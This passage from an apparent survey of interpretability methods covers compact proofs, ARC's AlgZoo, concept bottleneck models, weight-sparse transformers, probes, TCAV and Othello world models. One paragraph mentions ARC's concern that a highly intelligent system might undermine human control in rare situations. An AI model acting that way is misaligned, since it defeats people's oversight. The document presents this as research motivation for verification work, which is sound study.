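Both teams had studied the weights closely and supported their conclusions with interventions, so more interventions of the same kind were unlikely to settle the matter.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it permits

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter test. They write a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. The steps of that calculation, plus an argument that the program never overestimates, prove the minimum. Running the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof enormous, while doing no calculation proves only that accuracy is at least zero. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof that still guarantees high accuracy, so they score an explanation by the proof's length and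 by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy.

They tried this on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the one just below it, then copy whatever receives the most attention. There are 64⁴, or almost 17 million, possible inputs. One shortcut to the proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average, so a mixture of wrong numbers can do no more harm than the worst of them alone. It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation:

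| Basis of the proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Arithmetic operations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| The full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The full explanation, with cruder bounds on sums | 34.9% | 2 million |

The last two rows differ in how they handle worst cases. If two parts of a network depend on the same number, a proof that takes little compute may assume the most harmful value for each part separately, even though the number cannot have both values at once. Gross and colleagues found a way to remove much of this double counting.

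The proof must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out is as harmful as possible. This makes it far better evidence that nothing important was left out than an ablation, which shows only what happens when researchers set the remainder to zero or an average. The same assumption makes the method hard to extend. In these networks, the main pattern in the attention weights was about 620 times as strong as the next. Yet when the researchers approximated each of the matrices behind it separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the estimated error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee useless. In practice such errors mostly don't build up, but the researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why. A network with dozens of layers has many more places where a proof would have to assume the worst.

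Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the test to the group dispute and found that neither side was fully right. The weights do contain the matrices, but each neuron uses them only through the way they rearrange a few points. For five objects, the main family has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. This accounts for what both teams saw. The weights follow the matrices, and they also sort rearrangements into cosets, because the rearrangements that send a given point to the same place form a coset. It also explains why networks learned one of two families more often, even though their matrices are the same size. The more common family needs five points and 25 neurons, while the other needs ten points and 100 neurons.

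To turn this into a proof, the program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly and computes how far the right answer's score is above the next highest. Because of the symmetry, this margin is the same for every input, so the program only has to check one. It then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones, and counts the inputs for which the bound is too small for the answer to change.

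The coset explanation did not guarantee an accuracy above 0 percent for any of the 100 trained networks. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent for 45 of them, and checking it took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for running every input. For about half of the networks, the new explanation also guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues re-examined those networks and found that many departed from the explanation, for example because neurons for some pairs of points were missing. All 100 networks showed the patterns that the two earlier teams had reported, so without the failed proofs, Wu and colleagues might well have believed that they understood every network.

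They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and the results were again in the direction that explanation predicts. Passing such tests is therefore weak evidence for an explanation, though failing them can be strong evidence against it. A proof that guarantees accuracy close to the network's true accuracy is strong evidence for an explanation. A guarantee of zero is less informative because the proof may just have been too pessimistic, so the coset account could still be a correct partial description.

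### Tasks with exact answers

A compact proof needs a precise statement of what the network should do, such as "output the largest of the four numbers". No one has such a statement for "detect a tumour" or for Soares's happy people. Researchers could try to prove that a network agrees with the radiologists' labels on a set of X-rays, but a network that had learned to recognise the hospital might also agree with them. Without a definition of the intended concept, researchers could still find a shortcut by reading the network's computation, but they could not prove that there were no others.

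These researchers also knew from existing mathematics what to look for. Waves and rotations are the standard tools for modular addition, and matrices and cosets for groups. Stander and colleagues list this knowledge among their advantages, along with a small network and access to every possible input, but they still found the project difficult and the result surprising. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that even some modular arithmetic operations have no known formula to compare a network with, so it uses general measures instead, such as how few frequencies dominate the weights.

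A network may also not contain the formula that produced its training labels. In 2023 Stephen Casper challenged others to recover two secret labelling rules from small trained networks. Two researchers recovered the first. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, they did not recover the second but made a strong case that extracting it from the network would not be tractable.

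### Networks that still resist explanation

Michaud, Liao and colleagues' *Opening the AI black box* (2024) tries to automate the analysis of small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. Its program reduces a network to a list of states and rules for moving between them, then writes these out as Python code. The program succeeded on 32 of 62 simple tasks. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues' *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) studies a larger network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. It identifies channels in which a high activation at a square means that the network plans to push a box from there in a particular direction, but it describes the network as only partially reverse-engineered.

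Compact proofs have not yet been extended to larger models, chiefly because people have had to write them by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explores whether a crosscoder could automatically supply the explanation such a proof relies on. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one dictionary of features for several layers. The formal proof has not been written yet.

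In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded Gross and colleagues' work, released a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), whereas a language model has billions. ARC's *AlgZoo* reports that the largest of these networks its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 but did not succeed.

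ARC's standard for an explanation resembles that of Gross and colleagues, but requires an estimate instead of a guarantee. The explanation should allow the network's accuracy to be estimated from its weights at least as precisely as by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computation. Under a stricter version, the coincidences that the explanation has to take as given must total no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights.

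Several of the networks look for the second-largest number in a list. The smallest that ARC describes in detail has ten parameters and receives two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it has to find the smaller one. Its two output scores differ by a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, they are equal to within about one part in 2,000, which leaves a sliver of inputs where the network is wrong. The width of the sliver gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Finding the error rate by trial alone would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

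Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the list. The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC's researchers worked out that five neurons keep track of running maximums, some of which leave out one of the recent numbers. They used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected, and the researchers could not match them to anything in the handmade version. So they still don't know how the trained network solves the task or why it fails on nearly 5 percent of lists.

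This standard may be stricter than a safety check needs. Someone could rule out a particular shortcut without being able to predict a network's accuracy to several decimal places. But ARC wants to answer harder questions, such as whether a highly intelligent system would undermine human control in some rare situation, and it doubts that running the system on many test inputs would answer them. In 2026 it opened a public contest for methods that predict a network's average activations from its weights more accurately than sampling can. The contest begins with networks whose weights are random because ARC considers even tiny trained networks too hard a starting point.

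## Networks designed to be readable

ARC's 432-parameter network was not designed to be easy to explain, but researchers can restrict a network before training so that whatever it learns takes a form people can read.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts and hospitals should use readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones. She defines an explanation as a second model that imitates the unreadable one. It must be wrong on some inputs, because otherwise it could replace the original. An explanation that matches the original on 90 percent of inputs misleads users on the other 10 percent, and they can't tell which inputs those are.

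An imitation can also match the outputs while relying on different features. COMPAS is a commercial program, widely used in American bail and parole decisions, that predicts whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS's scores, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on facts such as age and criminal record, in a way too complicated for the formula to capture. Race is correlated with both, so the formula could have used race as a substitute for the effects of age and criminal record that it missed.

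This is a good argument against stand-ins such as TREPAN's trees, which reproduced only some of their networks' mistakes. It is weaker against studies of a network's own weights, such as the analysis of modular addition, where researchers could test each step by deleting parts of the network.

Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed data set varied by at most 1 percent. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions far more than switching algorithms did. The pneumonia study also supports her view, since its eight methods were about equally accurate.

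But her claim is strongest for data that come as meaningful features, such as age or number of past arrests, rather than as pixels. She believes designers can build some readability into image classifiers without losing accuracy, but concedes that readability is much harder to define for images. The obvious objection is that readable designs for images and text will be less accurate, or too expensive to build at a useful size. Two kinds of network make it possible to test this.

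### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two stages:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first stage, g, is a deep network that turns an image x into a list of scores ĉ, one for each concept the designers named, such as "bone spur". The second stage, f, computes the answer ŷ from those scores alone. If each score measures the concept it is named for, a doctor can see which concepts led to a diagnosis, and nothing else can have affected it.

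The training images need labels for every concept as well as for the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts from images, and f separately learns to predict the answer from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predicted scores.
- **Joint:** both stages learn together by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts, where the designers choose λ.

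They used 36,369 knee X-rays, graded from 0 to 3 for arthritis, with ten concepts assessed by radiologists. They also used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The knee errors below are root mean square errors, in grades:

| Network | Error in knee grade | Bird species wrong | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
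| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (using probes) |

The readable design did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it lowered accuracy on the bird task by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The loss can be much larger when the list of concepts is incomplete. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) reports that a plain concept bottleneck was 65 percent accurate on birds, compared with 80 percent for an ordinary network. On a task of adding handwritten digits, where the concept labels left out facts such as "the first digit is 5", the bottleneck was 23 percent accurate and the ordinary network 94 percent.

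A user can also correct the scores by hand. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that score, and f recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted scores with the true values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Networks with independent training improved most, because their second stage had been trained on true values.

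One joint network, trained with a low λ of 0.01, performed slightly worse when the researchers corrected its concepts. Its second stage evidently relied on something in the scores other than the named concepts. Correcting concepts by hand therefore also tests whether the scores represent the concepts they are named after.

### Shortcuts in the first stage

The first stage is still an ordinary deep network, and it can learn shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto one kind of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 62.7 percent of the species wrong, and the joint and independent networks got 48.2 percent wrong. The bottleneck probably helped because many species share an attribute such as black wings, so no single background predicts it. But the bottleneck networks also got about 7 percent of the attributes wrong, roughly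 twice the rate on the original photographs, so some of the attribute scores probably depended on the background.

The bird labels may encourage another shortcut. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) points out that some photographs therefore have labels for parts that are out of sight. If a bird is facing away from the camera, a network can only get "white throat" right by inferring it from something else, such as the rest of the bird. A network that learns to do this can score well on "white throat" without using the throat's appearance.

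### Leakage

Even a perfectly accurate concept score can encode information beyond the named concept, a problem known as leakage. Suppose any score above 0.5 means that a knee has a bone spur. A network could give 0.6 to a knee with a spur and mild arthritis, and 0.9 to one with a spur and severe arthritis. Both scores are correct for "bone spur", but the second stage can infer the severity of the arthritis from the exact score. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a unit labelled "young" that also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the network predict "male".

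Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested whether a bottleneck passes on more than its named concepts. They trained networks to assess knee arthritis with a single concept in the bottleneck and compared them with a model given that concept's true value. A network that passes on only the concept should do about as well as this model. Averaged over the ten concepts, the error was 0.69 with the true value, 0.68 with independent training, 0.64 with sequential training and 0.47 with joint training. For one concept, the error was 0.80 with the true value and 0.44 with joint training, close to the 0.42 that joint training achieved with all ten concepts. The single unit for that concept must have carried a great deal of other information about arthritis.

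With all ten concepts, the three kinds of network had errors between 0.42 and 0.44, so their accuracy did not reveal the problem. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended.

They also drew heat maps for individual bird concepts. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg, even with independent training. This is what one would expect if the networks inferred attributes from the species, but it is weaker evidence, because heat maps can mislead, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing heat-map methods may be unsuited to these networks.

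### Attempts to stop leakage

A unit can encode more than its concept because ordinary training rewards it for predicting the concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding anything else. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds a penalty to the loss for information in a unit beyond what its concept requires.

One common measure of leakage is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does. This difference is hard to estimate reliably. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that their measure depended on the type of classifier used to calculate it, and they tested it mainly on synthetic data.

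A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a surplus of 0.052 for a plain concept bottleneck, 0.098 for a design called CEM and 0.002 for one called ECBM. The ECBM's surplus is near zero only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so a reader can learn little from its concept scores about how it reached the answer.

The CEM has the opposite problem. It represents each concept with a whole vector instead of a single score, which leaves far more room for extra information. In the comparison by Hill and colleagues, it got 92 percent of the digit sums right, versus 23 percent for the plain bottleneck. If the named concepts don't determine the sum, most of that gain must come from information outside them. Some designs go further and connect the second stage directly to the image. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based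 Models* (2026) notes that removing this bypass can make a network much less accurate. But with the bypass in place, checking the concepts can no longer rule out that something else drives the output.

The reply to Rudin is therefore somewhat persuasive for images. A readable network can be as accurate as an ordinary one when designers can list everything that matters, as radiologists nearly can for arthritic knees. Otherwise it loses accuracy, and much of that loss seems recoverable only by letting the network also use information that no one has named.

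### Language models with few connections

Nobody could list the concepts needed to continue any piece of text, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections in a network without naming any concepts. In an ordinary language model, each neuron connects to thousands of others. The researchers forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections and people could hope to trace them.

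The researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. The sparsest models ended up with about one weight in 1,000. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero.

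To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with the rest of the model frozen at its average activations. At the same level of performance, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code about equally well.

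The clearest circuit closes quotation marks. In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quote must end with a double quote, and likewise for single quotes. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron has a positive activation at an opening quote of either kind. A second neuron is positive at a double quote and negative at a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head (a unit that copies information between positions) uses the first neuron's signal to select the position of the opening quote, ignoring the words in between.
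3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from that position to the current one.
4. A positive signal raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative signal raises the score of a single one.

The circuit has nine connections. It does the task almost perfectly on its own, and removing it makes the model do badly. This is good evidence that the model learned the intended rule, at least on these examples. But the two neurons and the attention head's two channels have 41 connections in all, so 32 of them play no part in this circuit. Some parts of the circuit also respond to other things in ordinary code.

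A second circuit showed that the model had not learned the intended concept. The task was to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list, so the model should have tracked how many brackets were open. Instead, it averaged an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and chose two closing brackets if the average was high enough. This average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among 20 symbols give 0.1, but among 200 they give 0.01, which is less than the 0.05 from a single open bracket among 20.

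Gao and colleagues predicted that the full model would therefore fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also made it close a simple list with two brackets instead of one by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on the long lists. Inspection worked as a check here because it uncovered a shortcut and showed which inputs would expose it.

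### The cost of sparse models

For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this a "terrible cost". His team does not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. The team also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as a challenge.

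One way around this drawback is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When Gao and colleagues changed the signal for quote type in a sparse model and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other kind of quote. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

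Limiting active neurons instead of connections may require fewer computing resources. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. To score readability, they had another language model describe what a neuron responded to, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. The predictions were right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for an ordinary model and 50 percent for guessing. The two trained models predicted the stories equally well, but the readable one needed eight times as many neurons per layer.

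In that model, a circuit of 11 neurons was enough to continue "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat" at 95 percent of the full model's probability. When the researchers deleted those neurons, the remaining ones still gave "eat" a fifth of its original probability, so other parts of the model also contributed to the answer.

### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

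Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits, which also looked readable. He then gave the search procedure a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to output "is" after a phrase with a man's name and "when" after one with a woman's name. The procedure found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95 percent of the time, though the model had no reason to have learned this rule. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about ten parts. The search can apparently create a computation, as well as find an existing one, by deleting the right combination of parts.

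Another of Drori's tests concerned shortcuts. In sentences with two people, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, where choosing the opposite of the second person's gender also works. The full model was right on 81 percent of sentences in which both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on this shortcut. Yet many of the circuits failed on nearly all such sentences. Someone who read one of those circuits would have wrongly concluded that the model used the shortcut.

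Drori blames the search procedure rather than sparse training. He also set deleted parts to zero instead of their average, which made the circuits smaller but, he thinks, possibly less faithful. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits fall short of the strictest tests of faithfulness. Their bracket circuit is more convincing than most because it correctly predicted mistakes by the full model.

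Comparisons of circuit size are sensitive to the test setup in other networks too. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) describes an image classifier from which researchers removed 90 percent of the weights. On 20 classes, its circuits measured 6.1 points larger than the original network's when the images were sorted by class, but only 1.46 points larger when they were shuffled.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) test one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They delete a weight, note where the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. The rule passes if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least three quarters of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply undoes at most a quarter.

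In the model from Gao and colleagues, 15 percent of the nonzero weights passed by their strictest count. In a pair of models with the same design, 9.6 percent passed in the sparse one and 1.5 percent in the ordinary one. Sparse training made individual weights considerably easier to describe, but at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights in either sparse model still had no short description that held up. Some of these weights hardly affect the output, and others may do something that a short description can't express. To rule out a shortcut by reading the weights, researchers would also have to account for the ones without a description.

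## Tests of whether a concept is encoded and whether it is used

Researchers looking for a particular concept usually study a network's activations rather than its weights. They test whether a layer's activations encode the concept, then whether changing those activations changes the output.

### Linear probes

According to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers have trained small classifiers on the internal vectors of language networks since about 2015. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear probe as a way to compare layers. To use one, a researcher runs labelled inputs through a finished network, records a layer's activations h for each input, and trains the probe to predict the labels from those activations. The network itself doesn't change. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe computes

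p = σ(w · h + b)

The vector w has one weight for each neuron. The probe computes a weighted sum of the neurons' activations and adds a constant b, and the function σ turns the total into a probability. With activations (2, 1), weights (1.5, −1) and b = 0, the total is 2 and the probability is 0.88. For a concept with several categories, the probe computes a total for each category and converts the totals into probabilities.

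Researchers keep probes this simple because a more powerful probe could learn the concept itself, even if the network doesn't usefully encode it. A deep network can learn to detect tanks from the pixels of a photograph, but that doesn't mean the pixels encode "tank" in any useful sense. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that the same is true of activations. If the activations preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

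Hewitt and Liang devised a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, and trained probes to sort words into 45 parts of speech. They then created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random category. "Dog" might be a preposition, for example, in every sentence where it appears. ELMo can't have learned these categories, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its selectivity:

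| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes score about equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units also learned the random version almost perfectly, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real task is poor evidence of what ELMo encodes. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of the same type scored higher on the random version (93.0 percent) than on the real one (92.3 percent).

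Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the test's assumption that success on a control task can come only from the probe. The paper's method got 74.48 percent of the random categories right, although a different test had suggested that the method did little learning by itself. Presumably the activations helped by encoding which word they came from.

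Controls therefore have to suit the experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will make the model answer correctly. Activations from early steps worked more often than those from later steps, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting an activation's position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for another.

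### Concepts that are present but useless

A selective probe is good evidence that a network encodes a concept, but not that the network uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed this by training networks to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so the concept of tense could not help with the task.

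Probes could still recover the tense. For one type of network, they were right 82.8 percent of the time when the network had been trained on past-tense sentences and 82.9 percent when it had been trained on an equally large mixture of tenses. Guessing would score 50 percent. The results were similar for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural.

Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent, which was still above chance. In artificial tasks, networks even encoded a property that the researchers had scattered through the data as random noise. So when an auditor finds that an X-ray classifier encodes the patient's sex, the classifier might be using it as a shortcut, or it might encode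 sex without using it, as the networks did with tense.

### Concept activation vectors

A linear probe's weights also define a direction in activation space along which the concept becomes more strongly present. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) use this direction to estimate whether the concept affects the output. Their method, TCAV, is one of the methods that researchers tested on planted hospital tags.

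To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", a user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary it draws, pointing towards the striped pictures. For each photograph x of a zebra, the method then calculates how the zebra score h would respond if the activations f(x) moved slightly in that direction:

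S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how much the score changes with each activation. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activations slightly in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score for the class is the share of its photographs for which S is positive.

Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

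"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The test used four networks, each trained with captions that matched the pictures at a different rate. Their accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much each had relied on the captions. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, a network's reliance on the picture depended on how reliable its training captions had been. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. When 50 people judged from heat maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

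TCAV also helped explain why a network that graded diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. For the mild grade, the network had a fairly high TCAV score for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight in mild cases.

The TCAV score counts only the sign of S, not its size. In many networks, the output is a weighted sum of the layer just before it, so the gradient in that layer is the same for every input. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV* that the TCAV score there can only be 0 or 1. A concept that barely shifts the output can then get the same score of 1 as a concept that dominates it. Scores can also vary between runs and between layers, so a concept can seem to matter in one layer and not in the next. Aslam and colleagues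 trace much of the variation between runs to the classifier that finds the direction, and reduce it by using a simpler formula.

TCAV gives only indirect evidence that a network uses a concept, because it calculates the effect of a tiny change in the activations without making one. Researchers get more direct evidence by changing the activations substantially and running the rest of the network. The direction TCAV finds for "striped" may also partly stand for "animal" if most of the striped pictures used to find it show animals.

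### A board that the network was never shown

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Players take turns placing a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. Every move must trap at least one disc, so which squares are legal depends on the colours of the discs already on the board.

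In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the next move in Othello, using 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it only the list of squares played in each game, in order, without the board, the colours or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

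The researchers then trained probes to say whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 percent of the time in every layer, not much better than linear probes on an untrained network (about 27 to 29 percent). Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time in the best layer, compared with about 26 percent for an untrained network. This gap suggests that the trained network, rather than the probe, did most of the computation needed to identify the state of each square.

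To test whether the network used the board encoded in its activations, Li and colleagues edited that board. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black, repeated this in the later layers, and let the network finish its prediction. If the network used the encoded board, it should now predict the moves that were legal on the edited board. They counted each legal move it missed and each illegal move it included as an error. Over 1,000 cases, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors against the edited board, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

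In another 1,000 cases, the edited board could never arise through legal play. The network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. These boards can't have occurred in training, so the network must have been working out legal moves at least partly from the encoded board.

Li and colleagues used the same edits to compare two networks, changing one square at a time and recording how much this affected the predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on expert games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about good moves.

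### Mine and theirs

Li and colleagues concluded from the failure of their linear probes that the network encoded the board in a complicated, nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation. The network did not encode discs as black or white. It encoded them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these labels swap after every turn:

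| | Black disc | White disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black to move | mine | theirs |
| White to move | theirs | mine |

Suppose the network encodes "mine" as +1 and "theirs" as −1 along one direction. A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, and a white disc gives the reverse. A linear probe that identifies colours correctly from this direction on black's turns will therefore get them wrong on white's. A probe with a hidden layer can take into account whose turn it is, which is why the earlier nonlinear probes worked.

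When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" and "empty", the accuracy of linear probes rose from 75.0 to 99.6 percent. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figure, 99.5 percent. Editing the board also became much easier, because Nanda and colleagues could add a multiple of the "mine" or "theirs" direction to each layer instead of adjusting the activations in many small steps. This averaged 0.10 errors, slightly fewer than the older method. Adding the "empty" direction could erase a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

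A probe can miss a concept that is present, readable and in use if researchers describe the concept in slightly the wrong terms. Othello offers few alternative descriptions to try, and the researchers could compute the true board at every move. A shortcut in a medical classifier can be described wrongly in far more ways, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the shortcut is absent.

Nanda and colleagues also found signs that the network doesn't base all its predictions on the encoded board. They compared the layer at which the probes first read every square correctly with the layer at which the network first had all the legal moves right. If the network always worked out moves from the full board, the board should come first. But from about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes came first, and this happened more often as the game went on. A cruder rule may be enough near the end,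 when almost every empty square is a legal move. Editing the board still worked in these late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network probably uses the board alongside something else. This is good evidence that the network encodes the board and uses it, but the test that it uses nothing else fails, even for a small network that plays a simple game.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the basic result to other models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and recovered the board with up to 99 percent accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards. The models' encodings of the board closely resembled one another.

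Probes have also found human concepts in AlphaZero, a much stronger player that learned chess by playing against itself, with the rules and board layout built in but no human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath and colleagues trained probes at many layers and stages of training for concepts that chess players use, such as whether one side has more valuable pieces. They could read many of these concepts from the network's activations. This is mostly evidence that AlphaZero encodes the concepts, rather than that it uses them. The method also reveals little about concepts that AlphaZero may have and chess players lack, because nobody could supply the labels for a probe.

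### Truth

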